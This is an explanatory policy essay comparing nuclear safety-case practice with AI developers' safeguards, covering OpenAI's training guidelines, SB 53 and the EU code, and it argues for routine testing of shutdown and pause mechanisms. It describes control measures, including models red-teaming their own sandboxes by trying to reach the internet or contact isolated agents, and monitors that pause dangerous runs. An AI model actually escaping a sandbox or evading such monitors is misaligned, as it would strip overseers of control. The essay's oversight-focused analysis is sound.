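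In Britain's established nuclear industry, operators must keep checking safeguards that are seldom used. Under the standard conditions of a nuclear site licence, the operator must have a safety case for any operation that may affect safety and review its safety cases periodically. It may not run the plant unless suitable safety mechanisms are connected and in good working order. It must also test safety equipment regularly and rehearse its emergency arrangements.

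On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines do not cover the use of finished models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said they were hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

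The proposal treats its rarely used safeguards unevenly. Under it, developers should repeatedly use partly trained versions of new models to attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models train. They should also have an alert that pages someone and automatically pauses a dangerous training run. The Indian Express reports no test interval or maximum failure rate for the pause, and no rule that training must stop if the pause is out of order.

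OpenAI's point about complexity applies to the monitor, which has to recognise behaviour that no earlier model showed. It is a weaker reason not to set a standard for the pause command, which is ordinary software that a developer can test with planted alerts.

By 18 November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox or contact agents they should be isolated from. This works like a very frequent proof test, so it could reveal a hole soon after a system change opens it. The result holds only for attackers no more capable than those models, and the next model may be more capable.

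A later proposal addresses this limit. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. An approval record would list passing such a threshold among the changes that end approval early.

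### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may comply with the underlying AI Act in other ways, and that the European Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

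| | SB 53 | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident response | The developer describes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | The provider assigns responsibility for the response, and a security team handles breaches |
| First report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Regular review | Of the framework, at least once a year | Of the safety report on the most capable models, at least every six months, with exceptions |
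| Evidence that safeguards work | The developer describes how it uses third parties to assess them | The provider tests safety measures in as much depth as its risk decision depends on them |
| Test of the incident response | Not required | Not required |

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A developer could therefore comply even if nobody has ever run its response plan. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that kill, injure or cause catastrophic damage, so developers would not normally have to report a shutdown that failed in a drill. But developers must follow their own frameworks, so one that promised in its framework to test the shutdown every quarter would have to do so.

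The EU code comes closer to an approval record. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a provider to explain why a model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the provider must update its report. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

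The code also requires providers to evaluate whether safety measures work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. A provider whose argument depends on an automatic pause would have to test the pause, but the duty doesn't clearly extend to testing the people who answer the alert. A provider may also have to withdraw a model whose risks have become unacceptable, but the code doesn't require the provider to show beforehand that it can do so, and the draft AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap.

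Researchers have recommended filling part of this gap with exercises. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, so the trigger that an approval record would need is missing. It recommends defined escalation procedures and regular training exercises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses. By talking through an incident, staff may discover that they disagree about when to stop a model, but they won't find a broken stop command unless someone runs it.

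A developer could add such tests to its framework without waiting for a new law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under both SB 53 and the EU AI Act, so a commitment in it to run the shutdown on a schedule and record the results would apply under both laws.
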